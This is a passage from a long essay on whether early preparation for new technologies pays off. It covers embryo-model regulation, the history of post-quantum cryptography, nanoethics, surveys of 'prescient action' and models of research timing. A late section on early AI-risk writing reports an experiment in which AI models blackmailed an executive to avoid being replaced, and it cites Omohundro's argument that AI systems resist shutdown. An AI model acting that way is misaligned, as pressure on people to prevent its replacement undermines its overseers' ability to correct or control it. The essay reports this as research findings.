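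Only Parliament can change the limit. According to the HFEA (2026) papers for July, the regulator's chief executive picked out two bills of interest from the 2026 King's Speech. Neither was about embryos; one concerned the health service and the other regulators in general.

Embryo models are a harder problem for the law. Scientists make them from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, and some closely resemble real embryos. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team in Israel grew models that looked like two-week-old embryos after about eight days in culture, so a 14-day limit would mark a different stage of development for them than for an IVF embryo. The 2008 Act is also of limited help. Parliament made it broad enough to cover cloning, but its definition still refers to eggs undergoing a process that can result in an embryo, and these models start without an egg.

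British scientists have followed a voluntary code for stem-cell-based embryo models since July 2024. It forbids putting a model in a womb and requires a committee to review each project, but it sets no single time limit. In 2025 the international stem cell society added a ban on growing a model until it could survive as a baby. These bans cover an action and a result, so they would apply whatever cells a scientist started with. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) describes an ethical framework for the research that Naomi Moris and colleagues proposed in September 2026. The framework starts from the question of which features of a developing model matter morally, which Warnock's committee could mostly settle with a count of days.

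## Cryptography prepared for quantum computers, 1978–2026

AI Impacts listed cryptographers' preparation for quantum computers as a promising case. Cryptographers can find many of their mistakes early by inviting others to attack their ciphers, whereas British lawmakers learned that their clause on cloning was faulty only after Dolly the sheep was cloned.

### What Shor's algorithm would break

When a browser connects to a bank, the two must agree on a secret key over a line that others may be watching. Public-key encryption lets them do this by giving the bank a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the bank has the private key that unlocks it. RSA, a widely used system from 1977, relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product.

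Suppose the bank picks the primes 3 and 11. It publishes their product, 33, and tells customers to raise their number to the seventh power, divide by 33 and send the remainder. A customer who wants to send 4 gets 16,384 and sends the remainder, 16. The bank cubes 16 to get 4,096, divides by 33 and is left with 4. It knows to cube the number because (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and 7 × 3 is one more than 20. Anybody who can factor 33 can work this out too. A typical RSA key has 617 digits, and *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that the best attack on one with an ordinary computer takes about 2^112 operations, or 5 followed by 33 zeros.

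In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor found a much faster method for a machine that did not exist. Shor, in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, turned factoring into a search for a repeating cycle. To factor 33, take a number such as 5, keep multiplying by 5, and write down the remainder after dividing by 33 each time:

5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1

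After ten steps the list reaches 1 and starts again. The number halfway along is 23, and its square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33. So 23² − 1, which equals 22 × 24, is a multiple of 33. The factors of 33 can be found in these two numbers, since 22 is divisible by 11 and 24 is divisible by 3. Some starting numbers fail, in which case one tries another.

For a 617-digit number the cycle is far too long to write out. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, so it can hold a great many of these remainders in one state. Reading the state directly would yield only one of them, at random. Before reading it, Shor's algorithm makes the parts of the state interfere, as waves do, so that results that do not fit the length of the cycle mostly cancel out. A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main system on the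 web.

### Codes and lattices

Robert McEliece, an American mathematician who worked on communication with spacecraft, had published one possible replacement sixteen years earlier, in 1978. Signals from space arrive with errors, so engineers add extra digits that let the receiver correct them. In McEliece's system, the sender adds errors deliberately. The public key is a scrambled version of an error-correcting code, and the private key describes the original code, whose structure makes the errors easy to remove.

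McEliece did not design his system with quantum computers in mind, since physicists began to discuss them only around 1980. Few people used the system because its public key took up about half a million bits, compared with under a thousand for RSA at the time. In 2008 Daniel J. Bernstein, Tanja Lange and Christiane Peters showed that 200 processors could break the system at its original key size in a week. Larger keys restore the security, and nobody has found a quantum attack on it comparable to Shor's algorithm, which could break RSA.

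Lattice methods also began partly for other reasons. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and in hundreds of dimensions, finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is very hard. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai at IBM proved that certain random lattice problems are at least as hard as the worst cases of other lattice problems. A cipher needs a problem that is nearly always hard, because people choose keys at random. The same year, three mathematicians at Brown University introduced NTRU, a fast lattice cipher.

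In 2005 the Israeli computer scientist Oded Regev introduced Learning with Errors, which *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) describes as "recovering a secret from noisy linear equations". Suppose the bank's secret is x = 3 and y = 7, and all numbers wrap around to 0 at 40. The bank publishes three equations, adding noise by shifting each answer by 1.

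| Equation | True answer | Published answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5x + 8y | 31 | 32 |
| 12x + 3y | 17 | 16 |
| 9x + 14y | 5 | 6 |

To send a 0 or a 1, a customer adds some of the equations together. The first and third add up to roughly 14x + 22y = 38. To send 0, she sends the numbers 14, 22 and 38. To send 1, she first adds half a turn of the clock, which is 20, to the 38, and sends 14, 22 and 18. The bank knows that 14x + 22y is really 36, so it subtracts 36 from the last number. Subtracting 36 from 18 gives 22 on this clock, which is close to 20, so the message was 1. If she had sent 0, the bank would have got 2, which is close to 0.

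To solve the equations with school algebra, an eavesdropper has to eliminate x from the first two by multiplying one by 12 and the other by 5 before subtracting, which also multiplies the errors. The combined error can be as large as 17 in either direction, almost halfway round the clock. She could still try all 1,600 pairs of numbers in this example, but the middle version of ML-KEM, a standard built on a variant of Regev's problem, has 768 secret numbers and wraps around at 3,329, according to *Beyond LWE* (2026).

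Regev proved that a fast way to solve random cases of his problem would give a quantum computer a fast way to solve the worst cases of some well-studied lattice problems. Nobody has proved that those problems are hard. The evidence is that many people have tried to solve them and failed.

These researchers got their own meeting in May 2006, when the first PQCrypto workshop took place in Leuven, Belgium. It brought together people who worked on codes, lattices and other approaches, roughly as the rocket congresses had brought together space lawyers.

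### A contest open to attackers

In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for algorithms to replace RSA and elliptic curves. It received 82 and accepted 69 as complete. Each team had to publish a full description and working code, so rivals could begin attacking the entries at once, and they broke several within weeks. NIST cut the field to 26 in 2019 and to 15 in 2020.

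The attackers could try to break full-size keys with ordinary computers, or break small keys and estimate how much harder the large ones would be. They could also search on paper for quantum attacks, as Shor had. The same openness exposed false alarms. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that seemed to undermine Regev's problem, and within eight days two readers independently found a fatal error in it.

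Two of the strongest candidates failed in 2022. One was Rainbow, a 2005 method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update. It was one of three finalists for signatures when Beullens, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, showed how to recover a private key in an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop. The attack did this for the smallest keys the designers had proposed, and it weakened the larger ones too.

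SIKE relied on the difficulty of finding a route from one elliptic curve to another. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) dates SIKE's underlying method to 2011 and notes that NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round of review on 5 July 2022. Castryck and Decru's attack appeared online on 30 July. NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* reports that the first version took an hour on a single processor core for SIKE's smallest keys and less than a day for its largest. Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU* identifies the processor as an Intel Xeon E5-2630v2, a server chip from 2013. The final version of *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* reduced the time for the smallest keys to about ten minutes.

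The attack on SIKE used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, before SIKE existed. Specialists had studied the problem for eleven years without noticing that the theorem applied. A scheme's survival is only moderate evidence of its strength, since Rainbow was as old as Regev's problem when it was broken. More people have attacked lattice problems, and with a wider range of methods, so the evidence for their strength is better, but it is still the same kind of evidence.

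These failures did very little harm. Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic, had tried SIKE on real connections in 2019, but they combined it with an ordinary elliptic curve, so an eavesdropper would have had to break both.

NIST published three standards on 13 August 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices, while SLH-DSA descends from an idea that Ralph Merkle had in the late 1970s, also without quantum computers in mind. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. It passed over McEliece's own system, mainly because its keys are enormous.

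### When a code-breaking machine might arrive

Qubits are fragile, so engineers have to combine many physical ones to make one reliable "logical" qubit. Breaking RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography would take between one thousand and a few thousand logical qubits, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, while current machines have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical ones.

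The gap has narrowed mostly because theorists found ways to run Shor's algorithm with fewer qubits. *Brace for impact* (2025) traces the decline in the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break a 617-digit RSA key, starting from 20 million. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives a still lower estimate, using a type of qubit that suppresses one kind of error.

| Year of estimate | Type of machine | Physical qubits | Running time |
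|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | Superconducting | Under 1 million | Several days |
| 2026 | Superconducting, with many more links between qubits | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The smaller machines may be harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the design with under 100,000 qubits connects each qubit to ten others and does not yet have an efficient way to decode its errors. In 2021 two French physicists described a design that needed only 13,436 qubits, but it would have taken 177 days to run and assumed a quantum memory that nobody had built. The number of qubits a design needs is therefore a poor guide to when such a machine will exist.

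Forecasts of the date vary widely. In the Global Risk Institute's 2024 survey, experts on average put the chance that a machine able to break RSA would exist within ten years at between about 19 and 34 per cent. The survey predates the sharpest falls in the table. IBM said in 2025 that it planned a machine with 200 logical qubits for 2029 and one with 2,000 for 2033. If it kept to that schedule, the first attacks would become feasible in the 2030s.

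Governments and companies have brought forward their deadlines for adopting quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order moved the deadline for American federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and that Google is aiming for 2029. These dates reflect how much risk the government and Google will accept, and don't predict when a quantum computer that can break current encryption will arrive.

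### Deployment by late 2026

A spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Suppose a hospital sent a patient's file in 2020, the file has to stay private until 2050, and somebody copied it in transit. If a code-breaking quantum computer arrives in 2035, the file is exposed for the remaining fifteen years, even if the hospital has since upgraded its encryption. Replacing digital signatures is less urgent in this respect, because a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery.

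Companies have accordingly replaced key exchange first. A Cloudflare executive told Caballar (2026), in *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?*, that the company, which handles about a quarter of the internet, began work in 2017. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic through Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, says that a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve is the most widely available option and that ML-DSA signatures are far less available. Many websites still prove their identity with signatures that Shor's algorithm could forge.

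### The weaknesses of 2026

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking agency, told the owners of classified systems to speed up the change. The NSA and two other federal offices said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. NIST's post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses.

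Neither the agencies nor the companies named the affected systems. Valsorda infers from the NSA's list of algorithms to check that the weakness is in 256-bit elliptic curves, and that exploiting it doesn't require a quantum computer. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency already preferred larger curves and long RSA keys before the discovery. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, relays security expert Bruce Schneier's report that a reliable source told him one such curve, P-256, was broken. This report supports Valsorda's inference but relies on one unnamed source.

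Whichever system it is, the preparation has become useful against a danger it was not mainly meant for. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. NIST took almost eight years to go from its call for algorithms to finished standards, so an organisation starting from nothing in December 2026 could not have produced a tested replacement in time. It would have had to rely on stopgaps such as RSA or larger elliptic curves, which a quantum computer would also break. This is an inference, but the evidence for it is stronger than for the similar inferences about Mandl or Ramsey.

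The contest deserves credit more clearly than any one early author does. If McEliece had never published, NIST could still have chosen lattice methods, which Ajtai and NTRU's designers developed separately. The organised attacks on many candidates were harder to replace, because without them a standards body might well have adopted Rainbow or SIKE.

Installing a standard has also turned out to be harder than getting one. Soghoian fears that a rushed changeover will cause outages and cost far more than a planned one. Engineers could have avoided some of that by replacing old systems in the two years after August 2024.

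It is too early to say whether ML-KEM and ML-DSA will remain secure. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of structured lattice they use, a result unrelated to the weaknesses it disclosed in December. Outside cryptographers assessed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against even the smallest keys in the two standards, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, so it is impractical and much slower than previously known attacks. It is efficient only in that the number of operations it needs rises more slowly than anyone expected as one part of the lattice grows, and the standards fix the size of that part.

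CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten real keys. It advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the largest keys they can, and combine schemes that are based on different mathematics. It also wants systems in which engineers can replace a broken cipher quickly, much as Collingridge recommended for technology in general. That only helps if a replacement is ready, so CIRG asks NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

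## Studies of whether early work pays, 2007–2026

In 2007 the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that much of ethicists' early work on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices measured in billionths of a metre, was a waste of effort. Ethicists can rarely test their work before a technology exists, as cryptographers do when they look for ways to attack a cipher decades before anyone has a quantum computer to break it with. Other researchers later searched history for successful early action or built models of when to act, most of them to find out whether to start work on the risks of artificial intelligence.

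### From "if" to "then"

In 2003 three researchers in Toronto warned that the science of nanotechnology was advancing faster than the study of its ethics. Over the next six years, scholars responded with a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, according to *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009). Much of this work dealt with devices that could read thoughts or people who had overcome the limits of the human body.

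Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected that writers on the ethics of nanotechnology treated possible futures as certain. He accepted that if doctors could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. But enthusiasts had turned this into an accusation against anyone who doubted the research, however remote its success.

Nordmann gave brain implants as another example. In 2002, completely paralysed patients could use electrodes to spell out words at 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could manage 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, by 2020 they might communicate at the speed of speech if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from picking letters by concentrating to transmitting thoughts.

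Nordmann regarded moral attention as scarce. An ethicist who spends a year on mind-reading cannot spend it on deep-brain stimulation, which already relieved tremors and could also change a patient's mood. He contrasted such speculative work with the response to global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He and Arie Rip added that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate, because it made their promises more credible.

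Events have partly supported him. Nobody has built the molecular factories that were predicted to bring universal abundance, and governments have mostly regulated materials already on sale. Since 2013, for instance, the European Union has required cosmetics makers to list nanomaterials on the label.

Brain implants went further than he expected. In 2023, a Stanford University team decoded a paralysed woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, a little over a third of normal speed. In 2025, Stanford researchers decoded some sentences that volunteers only imagined saying, and tested a mental password to stop the implant from revealing private thoughts. Privacy had become a practical problem, but the researchers could design the password because they had recordings of imagined speech, which nobody had in 2007.

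The philosopher Rebecca Roache, in *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008), replied that avoiding speculation would leave science without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She thought ethicists should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, speculative or not. An unlikely danger can matter more than a certain one. A one per cent chance of harming ten million people means 100,000 victims on average, ten times as many as a problem that is sure to harm 10,000.

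But ethicists also need to ask how much their work would help. If a year's work prevents a tenth of the certain harm, it spares 1,000 people. If it prevents only a thousandth of the remote harm, because so little is known, it spares 100 on average. Nordmann and Rip made a similar point, arguing that people who thought it better to raise irrelevant concerns than to be unprepared had forgotten the other questions ethicists could have worked on.

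Armin Grunwald, who directs the German parliament's office of technology assessment, sought a middle position. He observed that if the critics were right, large parts of nanoethics were misguided. He proposed treating much of it as exploratory philosophy, which can clarify what people mean by "enhancement" or why a vision of the future appeals to them. He did not expect it to settle what officials should permit, because too little was known.

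This is sensible, but it makes such work hard to judge, because a clearer concept may never appear in a law. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warn that applying the same standard of impact to all bioethics may wrongly limit speculative work. But a funder still has to choose between projects and needs some reason to expect a speculative one to help.

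### Twenty leads at half an hour each

In 2020 Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked into 20 possible historical cases of "prescient action". The group defined this as a specific effort to address a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without broad scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether the effort was working.

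Korzekwa spent about 30 minutes on each lead, scored it from 0 to 10 on each of seven criteria that Alexander Berger first proposed in 2015, and took a weighted average of the scores.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | People acted long before they expected the threat | 20 |
| Feedback | They had little chance to learn from mistakes | 10 |
| Complex prediction | Their solution depended on a complicated forecast | 5 |
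| Novelty | They could not reuse an older solution | 3 |
| Severity | The threat was of global importance | 2 |
| Scientific concern | Few other scientists supported the effort | 2 |
| Specificity | The solution was useful for little else | 2 |

For comparison, he also scored Leo Szilard's efforts on the atomic bomb and the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. Researchers had already studied both cases in depth.

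| Score | Cases |
|---|---|
| Over 7 | Szilard (7.24), antibiotic resistance (7.11) |
| 6 to 7 | Open Quantum Safe (6.80), Nordic Gene Bank (6.74), preparation for geomagnetic storms (6.74), Fukushima nuclear plant (6.74), Swiss fortifications in the Alps (6.60), nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (6.14), disease of the Cavendish banana (6.12), WIPP, an American store for nuclear waste (6.02) |
| 5 to 6 | *The Population Bomb* (5.99), the year 2000 computer bug (5.76), Asilomar (5.70), Cold War civil defence (5.29) |
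| 4 to 5 | Preparations for a religious apocalypse (4.88), Hurricane Katrina (4.18), Iran nuclear deal (4.18) |
| Under 4 | Moscow–Washington hotline (3.90), English policy reforms of the 1800s (3.89), Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol (3.74), the US–Soviet "missile gap" (3.22) |

Korzekwa could not find enough information to score the twentieth lead, the PQCrypto workshop of 2006. None of the others scored higher than Szilard, and none was a clear case of prescient action. He thought six leads, including antibiotic resistance and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, might prove to be examples after more research. He ruled out the four at the bottom of the table because people were reacting to a problem, real or perceived, that had already appeared.

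The scores are very uncertain. Korzekwa gave each case a low and a high estimate, and the high estimates averaged 80 per cent above the low ones. More than half the leads could have scored above Szilard on their high estimates. The survey is therefore only weak evidence that prescient action is rare.

The highest-scoring lead, Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about penicillin resistance, shows how much the scores depend on the weights. AI Impacts put the warning more than twenty years ahead of the first documented cases of penicillin-resistant bacteria, but the actual lead time was close to zero. Fleming said in the same lecture that resistance had occasionally developed in the body, and by 1948 most of the staphylococcus samples at one London hospital were resistant.

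The survey's scale gives 9.6 points for twenty years' notice, 7.1 for ten years' and 2.75 for none. If Korzekwa gave Fleming 9.6 for years in advance, correcting that score to 2.75 lowers it by 6.85 points. The criterion has 20 of the 44 units of weight, so the total falls by 6.85 × 20/44, or about 3.1. Antibiotic resistance drops from 7.11 to about 4.0, between Hurricane Katrina and the Moscow–Washington hotline. With seven equal weights, the same correction would lower the total by only about one point.

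### Prescience and usefulness

A high score is also weak evidence that an action did any good, because none of the seven criteria measures success. Szilard ranks first, although Grace had found that his patent did not achieve its purpose. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, whose predictions of famine failed, scores far above Patterson, whose campaign helped get lead out of petrol.

Several of the criteria add points for conditions that make failure more likely: a lack of feedback, few allies and a complicated forecast to get right. NIST's contest for post-quantum ciphers would lose points for the open attacks that made it valuable. If those attacks lowered its feedback score from 7 to 2, its total would fall by 5 × 10/44, or 1.1 points.

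AI Impacts scored cases this way to look for efforts that resembled work on AI risk, which seemed to have all these disadvantages, and see how they had turned out. Its most useful result is that such efforts were hard to find. The average score for feedback was only 3.8, and no case scored above 7. Even people who seemed to be preparing blindly had something to learn from. The Swiss planned their Alpine fortifications after watching other countries fight, and earlier hurricanes offered lessons for Katrina.

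AI Impacts thought this could mean either that feedback is so common that people working on AI will get it too, or that AI is an unusual problem that offers very little. People may also mostly remember efforts that had feedback, because those were the ones that made progress.

### When to do the work

Even if early work can help, it may be better to do it later. In a 2014 essay on reducing the risk of human extinction, Ord argued that people foresee the distant future poorly, so a specialist who starts decades ahead may study the wrong danger. The specialist may also struggle with something that later tools make easy, or do what others would have done anyway. Ord thought research on a specific problem could easily be worth less than a tenth as much if done now rather than later.

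But he thought that work that improves later efforts, such as finding out which problem matters most or recruiting people, was better done early. An hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later, and he guessed that such work could be worth ten times as much if it came early.

Some research also has to proceed in stages, each of which depends on the last. Ord was least sure about this factor, because his examples from business took a couple of years at most. NIST's contest is better evidence, because hiring more cryptographers in the final year would not have replaced the years in which rivals attacked the designs, revised them and attacked again.

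Owen Cotton-Barratt, Ord's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that nobody knows when a danger will arrive. If it comes early, few people will have worked on it, so each extra year of work counts for more. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he assumed that every doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success, so going from 10 years of work to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

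He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, and asked colleagues for estimates. Their median answers were that:

- early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival
- present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival
- the late problem would receive 10 times as much work in total

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so an extra year of work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as one on late arrival. In a second model, early work attracted more people, who attracted more in turn, and the answer depended on how much work each problem had already received. His colleagues' median estimate was that the late-arrival problem had received three times as much work as the early-arrival one. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable.

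The answers varied too much to settle the matter. In the first model, combining the lowest estimates gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153.

The invented example of rainmaking machines shows how Ord's argument and Cotton-Barratt's favor opposite choices. Suppose that in 1921 a foundation can pay for ten years of legal work on a rainmaking treaty, or invest the money and pay for twenty years of work in 1951. Engineers will build the machines in either 1931 or 1961. Other people will have done 100 years of useful work by then if the date is 1931, and 1,000 if it is 1961. Half of what lawyers write in 1921 will still be useful in 1931 and a quarter in 1961, while everything they write in 1951 will be useful in 1961. Each doubling of useful work adds ten percentage points to the chance of a good treaty.

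| | Gain if machines come in 1931 | Gain if they come in 1961 | Average if 1931 has a 20% chance | Average if 1931 has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for work in 1921 | 0.70 points | 0.04 points | 0.17 points | 0.30 points |
| Pay for work in 1951 | 0 | 0.29 points | 0.23 points | 0.17 points |

The foundation should start at once if the chance of early arrival is above about 26 per cent, and wait if it is lower. Few people could estimate that chance well enough to tell 20 per cent from 30 for a machine nobody has built.

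The result also depends heavily on how much early writing stays useful, which varies with what people write. Mandl's rule on compensation would have needed little change after forty years, but Britain's clause on cloning was out of date before Parliament passed it. The model also assumes that somebody in 1961 will find and read what the lawyers wrote in 1921, but nobody would have found and read Anna Lind's pamphlet.

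Saving the money also has risks. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concluded that funders should probably be spending more now, and named the FTX Foundation among those with an important part to play. The foundation collapsed in November 2022 along with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it.

### An Englishman in 1780

Sceptics doubt that people living long before a great change could have done much about it. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to turn out well for people today. Even if he had known how important industry would become, it is hard to say what he should have done. Garfinkel concluded that a technology's importance does not by itself let anyone influence it. A person must also find something that could go either way and whose effects will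 be lasting and foreseeable.

Garfinkel mentioned a possible exception from the same period, the United States Constitution. Its framers met in 1787 and have influenced American government ever since. But they were designing a government that was about to begin operating, not trying to prepare for factories.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), the economist imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction and invasions of privacy by the police. He thought founding a field of study for any of these would have been absurd then, because people should build a field only shortly before they need it. His main exception was that people would have to prepare early for a danger that could appear suddenly, at an unpredictable time, and leave no chance to react.

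A lead time of a thousand years is too extreme to be a fair test, since writing about spaceflight, cloning and quantum computers was at most about fifty years early, and some of it was much closer. Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Overcoming Bias, 2022) makes the stronger argument that people have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how they worked. This helps explain why the Englishman of 1780 was helpless. But the details can come from theory, as when cryptographers learned from Shor's algorithm that they would have to replace RSA.

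### AI writing from before 2015

Nobody seems to have systematically traced which early writings on AI its later developers used. Garfinkel noted in 2018 that most arguments about catastrophic AI accidents predated the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's systems. The main works were Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. In their typical story, a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other. Its designers then give it a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and it pursues that goal so literally that it causes a disaster.

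Much of that story does not match what has happened since. Developers shape a system's behaviour while its abilities grow, instead of adding a goal at the end. Several companies have advanced at roughly the same pace, and current models are good at interpreting vague requests.

Some ideas have lasted better. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion", and the widely read scenario *AI 2027* (2025) is built around one. In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would try to avoid being switched off. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put models from several companies in charge of email at an imaginary firm, and many of the models sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Omohundro anticipated this behaviour, but his reasoning may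 not explain it, since the models had learned from text that includes many stories about machines that behave this way.

The sceptics' dates have fared worse. In 2007 Nordmann criticised Bostrom for asking people to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI by 2050. In 2019 Hanson said human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Ord reports in *Broad Timelines* that by early 2026 an article in *Nature* was arguing that the best systems had already reached general intelligence. Ord sets a higher bar for general intelligence but agrees that the point is debatable.

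Ord also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. By Hanson's own test, Dafoe started at about the right time. Ord's account is evidence that governments use people from the field, but not that doing so changes their decisions.

Ord's advice on what to leave until later follows from his uncertainty about when AI will transform the world. He gives a 50 per cent chance that it will happen by 2038, but his 80 per cent range runs from 3 years to 100. He favours some slow projects, such as training students or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive first, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value. He is less keen on plans tailored to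 today's leading companies and politicians, because they may be gone by 2035.

Hanson would leave more of the work until later. In *This time is always different* (Overcoming Bias, 2026), he argues against pausing AI development, partly because people learn about AI mostly by using it. Ord thinks some solutions need long thought as well as experience. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he cited the practice of sawing bombers in half in the open so that a rival's spy planes could confirm their destruction. But negotiators thought of this only after air forces had been flying such bombers for decades.
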